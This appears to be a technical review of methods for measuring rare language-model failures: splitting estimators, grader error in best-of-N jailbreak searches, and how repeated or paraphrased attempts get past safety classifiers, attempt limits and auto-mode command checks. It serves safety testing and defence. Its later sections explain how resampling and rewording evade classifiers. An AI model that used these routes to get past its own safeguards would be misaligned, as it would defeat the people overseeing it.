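The tester draws 1,000 prompts at random, scores the outputs and keeps the top 100, whose lowest score becomes the first threshold. A program then makes small random changes to the 100 prompts until it has 1,000 again, rejecting any change that takes the score below the threshold. The top 100 of the new group set the next threshold in the same way, and the tester repeats this until at least a tenth of the group counts as failures. If that happens in the fourth group, the estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × the share of failures in that group.

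The first group requires 1,000 outputs and each later one requires 900, so four groups require 3,700. For a failure rate of 0.0001, the relative error would be about 19% if the prompts in each group were independent. In practice the error is larger, because changed prompts resemble the ones they came from. Plain sampling with 3,700 outputs would be more likely than not to find no failures at this rate.

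### Splitting with access only to outputs

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, from September 2026, uses this procedure in a method called RareTrap. RareTrap doesn't need access to the target model's internals, so it also works on commercial services. It measures how often prompts cause extremely long or repetitive outputs, which waste computing power. It doesn't test for harmful content.

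RareTrap needs prompts that it can change slightly, so it draws 200 random numbers and uses a fixed formula to turn them into 40 tokens from a small open model's vocabulary. A small change to the numbers usually produces a similar prompt. The prompts are artificial strings of tokens, not realistic requests.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the fourth group, 33.5% of outputs reached the final target of 20,000 tokens, which gives an estimated rate of 0.0335%. For GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, the estimate was 1.3%, from 1,900 outputs. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest responses, hidden reasoning used up the entire token limit, so the user would have seen no text.

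The researchers checked the method against plain sampling in four cases, with five runs each. In each case, the average fell within the 95% margin of the plain-sampling estimate. They make no claims about the method's accuracy at rates much lower than those they checked.

The estimates depend heavily on which small model supplies the tokens. Replacing one small model with another changed the estimated rate of extreme repetition for Qwen3.8-27B from 5% to 0.09%. Both figures can be correct, because they describe different sets of prompts. Using the same small model for every target allows a fair comparison between targets, but, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* emphasizes, the results don't measure how often users would see the problem.

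Harmful content would be harder to measure this way than output length. Length rises gradually, so there is always a top tenth to keep. But if 990 of 1,000 outputs are plain refusals with the lowest possible score, the scores don't show which of those prompts came closest to working.

### Splitting inside the model

Internal values can provide the missing signal, because they may show where an output is heading before the model finishes it. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues published a method that splits partly written outputs to one prompt. It starts many outputs with equal weights and pauses them at set points. At each pause, a program groups the outputs by their internal values, copies some from the sparse groups and drops some from the crowded ones. The outputs then in each group share that group's total weight.

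For example, suppose 100 beginnings each have a weight of 0.01, and 98 look like refusals while two look like answers. The program continues 50 copies from each group. The 50 copies that look like answers share a weight of 0.02, or 0.0004 each. If ten of them end up unsafe and none of the copies that look like refusals do, the estimated p is 10 × 0.0004, or 0.4%.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups, so poor grouping only makes it less precise. All the text comes from the original model, so a tester can also change the definition of failure later and reuse the same outputs. Importance sampling, by contrast, uses an altered model, and one built for one kind of failure might rarely produce other kinds.

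*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) applied splitting to the small models and single-token events from 2024. The method changes the models' internal values directly, without any text. It measures progress by the gap between the target token's score and the highest score of any other token, and the event occurs when the gap reaches zero. To keep the internal values realistic, it fits a probability distribution to values from ordinary prompts, but some of the values it reaches may still not correspond to any real prompt.

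They also criticize the earlier way of scoring estimates. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, and r − log r − 1 is infinite when the estimate is zero. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, but a tester in practice wouldn't know those rates. Parulekar and Liu propose a different error measure:

∫ (x − t) / (x + ε)^α dx, from x = t to x = the estimate

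Here t is the true rate, and the small constant ε keeps the error finite when the estimate is zero. The setting α controls how heavily the formula penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. When α is about 1.5, an estimate ten times too low gets the same penalty as one ten times too high, and larger values penalize underestimates more. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula gives the 2024 measure.

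Which method performed better depended on α. When overestimates and underestimates counted equally, splitting performed better than the recombination of internal values on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as well on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted for more, recombination performed better because its estimates tend to be too high. A tester deciding whether a model is safe to release might reasonably prefer that bias.

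Even the true rates in this benchmark are uncertain. An event with a rate of one in a billion should occur only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured rate has a relative error of about 48%.

### What each method needs

| Method | What the tester needs | What the rate describes | Finds real failures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over prompts | Weights and the probability of each prompt | Random prompts | Yes |
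| Steered copy | Weights, token probabilities and some failures for tuning | Outputs to one prompt | Yes |
| Retrained copy | Weights, token probabilities and a stand-in score | Outputs to one prompt | Yes |
| Splitting partly written outputs | Internal values and a score for finished outputs | Outputs to one prompt | Yes |
| RareTrap | Outputs and a graded score | Artificial prompts | Yes |
| Recombining or splitting internal values | Internal values near the final layer | Random prompts | No |

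These methods all estimate a failure rate, while most red-teaming methods only find examples of failures. Wu and Hilton point out that a red-teaming method can also estimate a rate if the tester can calculate how much more likely the search made each prompt than plain sampling would. This is possible when the search draws prompts from a known distribution, but usually not when an attacker model freely rewrites them in response to the target's replies.

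Outside testers of commercial models usually can't access weights or internal values, so they can use only plain sampling and methods like RareTrap. The companies that own the models could use any of the methods in the table.

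## Grader errors when only the worst output counts

A grader that wrongly flags one safe output in 100 is accurate enough to measure a failure rate of 20%, because the measured rate would be about 21%. The same grader is nearly useless in a search for rare failures, because every attempt is another chance for a wrong flag, and one is enough to count a request as broken.

### How false alarms accumulate

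Suppose a request has a true p of 0.1% and the grader has a false positive rate of 1%. For simplicity, assume that the grader catches every real failure and that its mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one real failure and the chance of at least one false alarm then both follow the formula for independent attempts:

| Attempts | At least one real failure | At least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
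| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 100% |

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a grader with a 1% error rate would count about 39.5% of requests as broken after 50 attempts at each, even if every output were safe.

In a search of N attempts, the chance of a false alarm is at most N times the grader's false positive rate, so errors matter little while that product is small. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses this bound to show that small searches behave almost as if the grader were perfect. Large searches need an extremely accurate grader. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%, the false positive rate has to be under one in 2,000 for 100 attempts and about one in 200,000 for 10,000 attempts. By the rule of three, confirming the first rate would take about 5,800 human-checked safe outputs with no false alarms, and confirming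 the second would take about 580,000.

Published error rates are much higher than that. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six graders with the majority vote of three experts on 300 prompts and responses. False positive rates ranged from 9.0% to 64.2%, and Llama 3 70B, the grader chosen for the benchmark, had a rate of 11.6%. With that grader, 100 attempts at a request would almost always produce at least one false alarm.

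These graders are now old, and the 300 items were harder to grade than the outputs of a typical search. The items included 100 harmless exchanges written to resemble harmful ones, while most outputs in a real search are plain refusals, which graders rarely get wrong. A grader's false positive rate therefore depends on the mix of safe outputs, so a tester has to measure it on outputs from the search itself.

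Graders that agree on single outputs can disagree widely when each request is sampled many times. In the Llama 2 experiment from October 2026, none of the three graders flagged any of the 50 requests when each had one output. With 100 outputs per request, keyword matching flagged 100% of the requests, a fine-tuned classifier 80% and a model grader 50%.

Keyword matching could have gone from 0% to 100% with a low error rate. If it had flagged every output with the same 4% probability, it would have had a 13% chance of flagging none of the 50 single outputs, and a 43% chance of flagging at least one of the 100 outputs for every request. A check on single outputs could easily miss a fault that determines the whole result at N = 100.

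Some attacks also cause more false alarms than others. Nguyen and colleagues tested one that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. Across three models, keyword matching counted 144 of 150 cases as successes, while the model grader counted four. For one model, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English. The attack ranked first of eight attacks under keyword matching and last under the model grader.

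### What one flag is worth

Precision, the share of flagged outputs that really are unsafe, follows from counting the two kinds of flag. Let t be the grader's recall, the share of unsafe outputs that it flags, and let f be its false positive rate. Out of all attempts, a share tp are real failures that the grader catches, and a share f(1 − p) are safe outputs that it flags by mistake. So

precision = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

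If 0.1% of outputs are unsafe and a grader catches all of them but also flags 1% of safe outputs, its precision is 9.1%, so about 10 of every 11 flags are false. If the false positive rate equals the share of outputs that are unsafe, about half of the flags are correct.

Many searches stop at the first flag, which causes a second problem. Iyengar proves that the share of such searches that end on a real success is

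precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

where s is the chance that the grader flags any one output. In the example, s is about 1.1%. After 100 attempts, 67% of searches have stopped, but only 6.1% have stopped on a real failure. If the tester had kept going after false alarms, 9.5% would have found one. The share that stop on a real failure can never exceed 9.1%, however large N is, whereas a search that continued after false alarms would eventually almost certainly succeed.

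For a single request, precision stays the same from one attempt to the next. Over a whole benchmark it falls, because the easy requests break first and leave the search with requests that rarely produce real failures. In the earlier Beta example, where the average p over all requests starts at 5%, a grader with f = 1% and perfect recall would perform like this:

| Attempts already made without a flag | Average p of remaining requests | Precision of the next flag |
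|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 84% |
| 94 | 0.3% | 23% |
| 994 | 0.03% | 2.9% |

The grader is equally accurate in every row. A tester who found most of the grader's first few flags correct, and assumed the same of later ones, would be badly wrong.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in programming. They had models write 200 programs for each problem in HumanEval, a standard benchmark. They accepted the first program that passed the benchmark's own unit tests, then checked it against a larger set of hidden tests. The more attempts they allowed, the larger the share of accepted programs that were wrong. Most problems were either very easy or very hard for a given model. The models solved the easy ones within a few attempts, which left the hard ones, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong.

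The researchers then gave one point for each correct program and subtracted points for each wrong one that passed. With a penalty of four points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined. With a large enough penalty, it was zero. Precision fell steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but much more gradually for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. These models all date from 2024 or earlier.

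A safety tester can't solve the problem by stopping after five attempts, since that would also miss most rare failures. But Stroebl and colleagues' other main result applies directly to safety testing. Weaker models' passing programs were more often wrong, and drawing more samples doesn't change that. If only 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, unlimited attempts can't make it as accurate as a model that is right 90% of the time on its first try.

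Iyengar's October 2026 study repeated the comparison with 17 models but measured the share of wrong programs that pass. This share rose with model ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, probably because a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right. The two findings are compatible. If the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, these rates give a precision of 88% for the weak model and 97% for the strong one. In safety testing, the same grader's error rates may therefore differ from one target model to the next.

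### Failures that the grader misses

Random misses only slow a search down. If the grader catches a share t of unsafe outputs, and whether it catches one is a matter of chance, the probability of a detected failure is

1 − (1 − tp)^N

A recall of 50% therefore has the same effect as halving p. With p = 1%, the chance of detecting a failure within 100 attempts falls from 63% to 39%, and 200 attempts bring it back to 63%. Stroebl and colleagues treat missed successes as a smaller problem than false successes because a programmer can keep sampling until a correct program passes.

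They also mention the case in which the grader rejects every correct answer to a problem, and say it is unclear whether this happens in practice. In safety testing, this kind of error is a serious possibility. A grader might flag dangerous instructions in plain prose but miss them whenever they appear inside a story. If a request produces only failures that the grader misses, t is zero, and 10,000 attempts will find no more failures than one attempt would. In the results, the request will look the same as one that the model always refuses.

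Nguyen and colleagues' data contain a likely example. Their model grader counted 56 of 150 responses to the storytelling attack as successes, and the fine-tuned classifier counted none. If those 56 responses were harmful and the classifier had even a 10% chance of catching each one independently, it would have had only a 0.3% chance of missing them all. The researchers point out that the two graders may instead have defined success differently. Either way, grading more attempts with the classifier would probably not have closed the gap.

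### Keeping the highest score

Some graders give a score instead of a yes or no, and the tester keeps the highest-scoring of N outputs. An output can score highly because it is very harmful or because the grader overrated it, so keeping the highest score selects for both. If true harm and the grader's error both follow bell curves with the same spread, the error accounts on average for half of the difference between the top score and a typical one. As N grows, the selected output still becomes more harmful on average, but only half as fast as its score rises.

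With other distributions, a larger N can make the result worse. Suppose a grader gives its top score to 0.1% of outputs, of which 20% are harmful, and its second-highest score to 5% of outputs, of which 60% are harmful. All other outputs are safe. With N = 50, the winner usually has the second-highest score, and the winner is harmful 54% of the time. This falls to 35% with N = 1,000 and to 20% with N = 10,000, when nearly every search includes an output with the top score. Iyengar proves that, in general, the chance that the winner is a real success approaches the grader's precision at the top of its scale as N grows.

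A simple formula limits how far this selection can distort a model's outputs. Take an output that scores higher than a share u of all outputs, and assume there are no ties. It wins if the other N − 1 outputs all score lower, which makes it N × u^(N − 1) times as likely under best-of-N as in an ordinary draw. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions, is the average logarithm of this ratio over the winning outputs. Among winners, the average of log u is −1/N, so the divergence is

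log N − (N − 1)/N

If some scores are tied, this is an upper bound. It grows slowly, from 1.4 for N = 10 to 3.6 for N = 100 and 8.2 for N = 10,000. The ratio itself cannot exceed N. An overrated output with a probability of one in a million therefore has at most a 1% chance of being selected from 10,000 samples. One with a probability of one in 1,000 will almost certainly be selected if nothing scores higher.

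This risk is already known from reward models, the graders that developers use to train language models. Stroebl and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis by Leo Gao and colleagues of how optimizing against such a grader can make true performance worse. Later results show that the outcome depends on the task. Iyengar examined a combined score from many graders on two sets of questions. On competition mathematics, the highest-scoring answer was correct 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when graders only accepted or rejected answers. On difficult science questions, the highest-scoring answer was correct only about 43% of the time, worse than choosing at random among the answers that a single yes-or-no verdict had accepted (46% to 49%).

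An attack that uses a grader's scores to improve its prompts may learn to exploit the grader's errors instead of breaking the target model. JailbreakBench tries to prevent this by forbidding attackers and defenders from using its official grader while developing their methods. Chao and colleagues also reserve the right to check submissions by hand and mark those with many false positives.

### How often flagged outputs are harmful

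In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) report the largest human check of flagged outputs. They ran five attacks on four open models from 2024 and 2025, using 100 HarmBench requests. The StrongREJECT grader scored every output, and people labelled 6,642 of those it flagged. Labels ran from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or above counted as harmful. The labellers judged whether the model was trying to comply, so code that didn't work could still count as harmful.

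The researchers then compared four other graders with these labels on a subset that was half harmful and half harmless. The graders' average accuracy, which the paper gives as 57% in one place and 53% in another, was barely better than guessing. On Llama 3.1 8B, the grader JailJudge scored a harmful output above a harmless one 64% of the time for GCG, but only 48% of the time for a version of GCG that uses a grader's scores to guide its search.

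The comparison with a coin flip applies only to outputs that StrongREJECT had already flagged. This sample excludes plain refusals, which are easy to grade and make up most of a search's outputs. If graders labelled 9,000 refusals correctly and guessed on 1,000 difficult outputs, their overall accuracy would be 95%. But flagged outputs decide the result of a best-of-N search, so poor accuracy on them matters a great deal even if overall accuracy is high. Because the sample contains only flagged outputs, the study also can't measure how many harmful outputs StrongREJECT missed.

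The paper's counts and percentages conflict. It reports 1,437 harmful outputs (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The counts are probably right and the percentages swapped. The paper says each level from 1 to 5 had fewer outputs than the one before, so the two harmless levels must hold at least 40% of the labels, not 22%. If the counts are right, only about 22% of the labelled flags were correct.

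Grader errors inflated best-of-N's success rate the most. Schwinn and colleagues corrected for the errors by multiplying each attack's success rate by the grader's precision on that attack's outputs. In the case they highlight, this moved best-of-N from the highest success rate of all the attacks to the lowest. Best-of-N made up to 10,000 attempts per request, so one would expect it to accumulate the most false alarms.

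This correction doesn't undermine the success rates in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, because people checked every flagged output in that study. The researchers knew that repeated sampling could exploit an imperfect grader, and they also filtered out the most common false alarms automatically. The filters excluded responses of 50 words or fewer, responses that differed from the request by eight words or fewer, and responses with phrases showing that the model was only trying to decipher the scrambled text. The correction does matter for studies that run the same attack and report the grader's verdicts unchecked.

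The type of grader also affects which errors are common. In June 2026, Yang Gao, in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four graders with human labels on 596 outputs, about 45% of which were harmful. One was a classifier trained for the task, and the others were general chat models with a short grading instruction. The last two columns below follow from Gao's figures:

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Share flagged | Share flagged × precision |
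|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 17% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 89% | 6% | 3% | 3% |

Depending on the grader, the reported failure rate on the same outputs would range from 3% to 53%. The classifier flagged too many outputs, and the chat models flagged far too few. All three chat models are small and date from 2024, and Gao didn't adjust the grading instruction for them, so the much stronger models available now may not have such low recall.

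### Correcting for precision

Gao recommends multiplying the reported success rate by the grader's precision, as do Schwinn and colleagues. In Gao's data, this lowers the classifier's reported rate from 53% to 44%, close to the true 45%. The correction doesn't help when chat models are the graders, because their main error is missing harmful outputs.

The correction is also unreliable when the precision was measured on a different set of outputs. Gao's figures imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of safe outputs. At that error rate, in a search where only 1% of outputs were harmful, its precision would be about 6% instead of 84%. The drop would be smaller in practice because a search contains more plain refusals, but a precision measured on a balanced test set still can't be applied to a search for rare failures without adjustment.

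A fuller correction uses both error rates. The grader flags a share q = tp + f(1 − p) of all outputs, so

p = (q − f) / (t − f)

This works for common failures but is unreliable for rare ones. With p = 0.1%, f = 1% and perfect recall, the grader flags 1.1% of outputs. A tester who estimates f at 1.2% will calculate a negative failure rate.

Even exact average error rates may not be enough, since a grader can be more lenient on some requests than on others. For the science questions, with 64 answers per question, Iyengar used average error rates to predict that using nine verdicts per answer instead of one would give a gain of 10.0 percentage points. The actual gain was 4.8 points. Using each question's own error rates gave a prediction of 4.6 points.

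Multiplying by the grader's precision can also overcorrect. Precision estimates the chance that one flagged output is harmful, but a request may have dozens of flagged outputs, and the request is broken if any of them is harmful.

### Collecting several flags

For this reason, Schwinn and colleagues suggest collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. If every flag had an independent 22% chance of being real, 12 flags would give a 95% chance that at least one was real.

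However, the flags on one request often have the same cause. Precision could also be 22% because every flag is real on 22% of requests and false on the rest. For example, a model might always answer one request with a harmless warning that the grader mistakes for instructions. Then 12 flags are no stronger evidence that the request is broken than one flag would be, although they give a human reader more to choose from.

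Schwinn and colleagues also propose dropping the requests that graders find hardest. Keeping the 41 easiest of their 100 requests raised average accuracy to 70%. Graders still misjudged three in ten flagged outputs, and a benchmark limited to easily recognized harms may miss the ones that graders handle worst.

### Asking the grader again

Grading an output several times removes the random part of a grader's error, as in the Qualcomm experiments that required ten harmful verdicts, but a grader that misreads an output once will probably misread it again. Requiring three flags in a row would cut a false positive rate of 1% to one in a million only if the verdicts were independent.

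Zhang and Martinez, in the 2026 revision of *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how much of the error repeats. Seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters each judged ten times whether an answer to a reasoning question matched a reference answer. On the main test set, the correlation between verdicts on the same answer was between 0.50 and 0.93. By the effective-number formula, ten verdicts were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. For the most correlated model, going from ten verdicts to 20 would raise the effective number only from 1.116 to 1.123.

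If harm graders behave similarly, a second verdict would repeat a false alarm between 50% and 93% of the time. Even at 50%, requiring three flags in a row would cut a 1% false positive rate only to about 0.3%, assuming error rates across outputs follow a Beta distribution. A search of 100 attempts would then have a 29% chance of at least one false alarm. The correlation could be higher or lower for harm graders, though, because judging harm is a different task from checking answers against a reference.

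Using different graders helps only when they make different mistakes. In Iyengar's mathematics data, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight graders. Taking the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen grader, raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. The proportional increase was slightly larger for wrong answers, so precision fell a little. On the science questions, the same procedure cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and accepted slightly more correct ones.

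The safety results look more like the mathematics ones. Schwinn and colleagues found requests on which their graders agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. One grader's accuracy was 54% overall but only 17% on outputs that the other three had all misjudged. So agreement between graders is weak evidence that a flagged output is actually unsafe.

### Having people read the flags

Human review is the most dependable remedy, and the work is limited because people need to read only the flagged outputs. With a precision of 9.1%, a reader would check about 11 flagged outputs for each real failure. However, the search has to continue after each false alarm. The searches in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* stopped at the first flag, so the paper's figures for what 10,000 attempts can achieve are probably somewhat too low.

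A small number of human labels can also correct an overall failure rate. Zhang and Martinez found that, for graders that could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, labelling 5% of the answers cut the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 29 percentage points to 3. They chose the labelled answers to match the true mix of right and wrong, so a random selection would help less. The labels didn't make the verdicts on individual answers more accurate, and ASR@N needs those verdicts because it depends on which requests have at least one real failure.

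People who read only flagged outputs can remove the grader's false alarms but can't find the failures it missed. A high-recall grader such as the HarmBench classifier is therefore a better first filter than a more precise one that misses most failures. To look for missed failures, the tester also has to read a random sample of unflagged outputs. Even if a sample of 1,000 contains nothing harmful, up to 0.3% of the other unflagged outputs could still be harmful, and at that rate 100 of them would have a 26% chance of including at least one harmful output.

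## Safety classifiers and published robustness figures under repeated attempts

A safety classifier does the same job in deployment as a grader does in a test. It checks a prompt before the target model reads it, or an output before the user sees it, and blocks whatever it judges harmful. A grader's false alarms do the most damage when the test is a search for the worst output, but a classifier's most damaging errors are misses, because an attacker needs only one.

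### When repeated attempts get past a classifier

With a classifier in place, an attempt succeeds only if the target model produces an unsafe output and the classifier lets it through. If the model produces an unsafe output in 20% of attempts and the classifier misses 1% of those outputs, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.01, or 0.2%.

The chance over many attempts depends on whether the classifier makes a new decision each time. Let p be the chance that the target model produces an unsafe output and m the chance that the classifier misses it. If every attempt gets an independent verdict, the chance of at least one success is

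1 − (1 − pm)^N

Now suppose the classifier screens only the prompt and always gives the same verdict on the same text, and the attacker keeps sending one prompt. All N attempts then depend on a single verdict. If that verdict is a miss, the attacker just has to wait for an unsafe output, so the chance is

m × (1 − (1 − p)^N)

This can never exceed m.

| Attempts | New verdict each time | One fixed verdict |
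|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 18% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 1.0% |

An attacker can get a new verdict from a fixed classifier by changing the prompt. How much this helps depends on how close the prompt is to the classifier's decision boundary. Suppose a classifier blocks any prompt that scores above 0.5, and rewording a prompt shifts its score along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the original prompt scores 0.6, about 2% of rewordings pass, and 100 rewordings have a 90% chance of including at least one that passes. If the original scores 0.7, the chance for 100 rewordings is 0.3%.

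A classifier that screens outputs also receives new text on each attempt, even when the prompt stays the same. Even if it always gives the same verdict on the same text, 100 attempts can still give the attacker 100 different chances to get past it.

### Self-checks and separate classifiers

*Depth, Not Breadth* measured how much it matters when a defense's verdict is sampled again on each attempt. The researchers repeated one prompt 100 times for each of 100 harmful behaviors. One defense was a self-check, in which the target model judges the request and then answers it within the same output. Another was a separate classifier that screened the prompt.

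On Gemma 2 9B, the self-check stopped 99.8% of attempts and the classifier stopped 95.6%. The self-check let through about 20 attempts, spread over 12 of the 100 behaviors, while the classifier let through about 440, all on just ten behaviors. If the classifier had failed independently on 4.4% of attempts at every behavior, it would have let through at least one attempt at nearly all of them.

To measure how much sampling contributed, the researchers repeated the test with the target model's temperature set to 0. They also tested a defense that asks a separate language model, always at temperature 0, whether the request is harmful. The table gives the number of behaviors lost at temperature 1 and then at temperature 0.

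| Target model | No defense | Self-check | Separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 97, then 74 | 12, then 0 | 21, then 17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 98, then 86 | 17, then 1 | 20, then 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96, then 83 | 59, then 16 | 21, then 13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 95, then 81 | 25, then 14 | 18, then 15 |

The self-check improved the most on every model relative to its losses at temperature 1, though on the largest model the difference between the two defenses was within the margin of error. At temperature 0, the self-check did better than the separate model on Gemma and Qwen. This suggests that its main weakness on those models came from repeatedly resampling its verdict, not from poor judgment.

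The researchers advise developers to screen requests in a deterministic call separate from the one that generates the answer. They didn't measure the drawbacks, which could include delays, extra computation and more refusals of harmless requests.

Giving the same verdict every time the same text appears helps much less when the wording changes between attempts. On Llama 3.1 8B with the classifier, repeated attempts elicited five unsafe behaviors when every attempt used the same plain wording and 52 when each used a different paraphrase. Without the classifier, the counts were 52 and 69. The classifier therefore reduced the count by 90% in the first case but only 25% in the second. The researchers also tried standardizing characters, capitalization and spacing before screening, so that randomly altered copies of a request would become identical, but all 100 copies remained different.

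A third kind of defense paraphrases the prompt several times and takes a vote. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, it cut the success rate of single attempts from about 50% to 33%, but the number of behaviors elicited at least once in 100 attempts fell by only two on Llama and four on Qwen. Lowering the success rate of each attempt by a third makes little difference to an attacker who expects dozens of successes.

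All four target models date from 2024, so the counts don't describe current systems. The difference between fixed and redrawn verdicts should still matter for any system with the same design.

### Limits on attempts

A provider can also limit the number of attempts, N. If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of success and the provider closes the account after five attempts, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 1%, compared with 18% over 100 attempts. To reach 1% over 100 attempts by improving only the classifier, the provider would need one that misses about a twentieth as many unsafe outputs.

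An attacker with 20 accounts can still make all 100 attempts. An even chance of success takes about 347 attempts, or 70 accounts. How well a ban works therefore depends on how much new accounts cost and whether the provider can tell that they belong to the same person.

A rate limit slows an attacker but doesn't limit the total number of attempts. At ten attempts an hour, one account can make 100 attempts in ten hours. The delay is still useful if someone at the provider reviews blocked requests and can act within that time.

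A provider can't ban everyone who sends five messages, so it would probably count blocked requests instead. The classifier's false alarms would then count against innocent users. Suppose it wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests and the provider closes an account at the fifth block. Among a million users who each send 1,000 harmless requests, about 3,700 would lose their accounts. Counting only recent blocks would protect most of them, but a patient attacker could then avoid a ban by waiting between attempts.

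Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, limits repeated attempts in its auto mode, where a classifier checks each action so that the user doesn't have to approve it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the program goes back to asking the user after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This keeps the agent from trying actions until the classifier wrongly allows one.

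However, the user may be a weaker check than the classifier. In an experiment Anthropic describes on the same page, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine ones. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts stopped it only about 5% of the time. A user who has just seen several blocks might pay more attention than these testers, who had no warning.

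If an agent tried three different dangerous commands and the classifier had an independent 89% chance of catching each one, at least one would get through about 30% of the time.

### Figures published by number of attempts

Anthropic now reports prompt-injection results for different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat notes that the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the technical document released with the model, separated the results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the more recent Claude Opus 5 says that the model's safety as an agent improved most over Opus 4.8 in resistance to prompt injection.

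The Japanese technology site TechFeed gives the figures, which come from a benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. Anthropic developed the benchmark with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The last column shows what the formula for independent attempts would predict if every case had the average chance of success.

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | Formula for 15 attempts |
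|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |

These two rates also limit how low or high the success rate could be with more attempts. If further attempts came at random from the same set of attacks, Opus 5's success rate at 100 attempts would be at least 2.0% and at most 22%, even if the 0.2% was rounded down from nearly 0.25%. A single-attempt figure alone would give a wider range.

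The Decoder reports rates of 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Claude Fable 5 at 15 attempts. The benchmark has only 28 scenarios, so differences this small could easily depend on which ones it includes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on this benchmark.

These results are harder to compare with the 33.6% at ten attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. According to TechFeed, the new benchmark replaced an older one on which Claude models had scored close to the best possible. The older figures may therefore come from a different set of attacks.

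The figures also depend on which safeguards are on. The Decoder reports that attackers had a 0% success rate against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, but only with auto mode on. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights but different safeguards, and Anthropic says which of the two it used in each test. Running the same attacks on both would show how much the extra safeguards contribute.

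### Measuring the cost of an attack

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much money an attacker would need. The researchers, who work with the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 techniques. An experienced red-teamer put together another 500. They tested the techniques on harmful requests in five areas, including chemical weapons and cyberattacks.

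A technique counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area. To save money, each technique was first tried on a few requests, and only the most successful ones were run on the full set. The results are from July 2026.

| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random | Universal, of 500 expert | Cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
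| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The first two costs are averages for a random search. About one random technique in 16 was universal on Grok 4.5, and about one in 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert succeeded 12 times as often on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini, so a skilled attacker could spend much less.

The last two costs are statistical lower bounds. Finding no universal technique among 1,000 is still compatible with a rate of up to 0.3%, or about one in 330. FAR.AI also warns in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that finding none is "not a certificate of safety".

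Unlike ASR@N, cost to break measures how hard it is to find one technique that works on most requests. Even if no such technique exists, every request could still be vulnerable to some technique. For example, if each of 100 techniques worked on a different 1% of requests, none would be universal, but an attacker who tried them all would always succeed.

Grader errors also have a different effect here. In a check of 600 outputs, the automated grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attempts and missed 23.6% of successful ones. False alarms hardly matter, because a useless technique would need them on more than 75% of requests to pass the threshold. Misses matter much more. If the grader missed 23.6% of successes for every technique, one that always works would have a measured success rate of only 76%, barely above the threshold.

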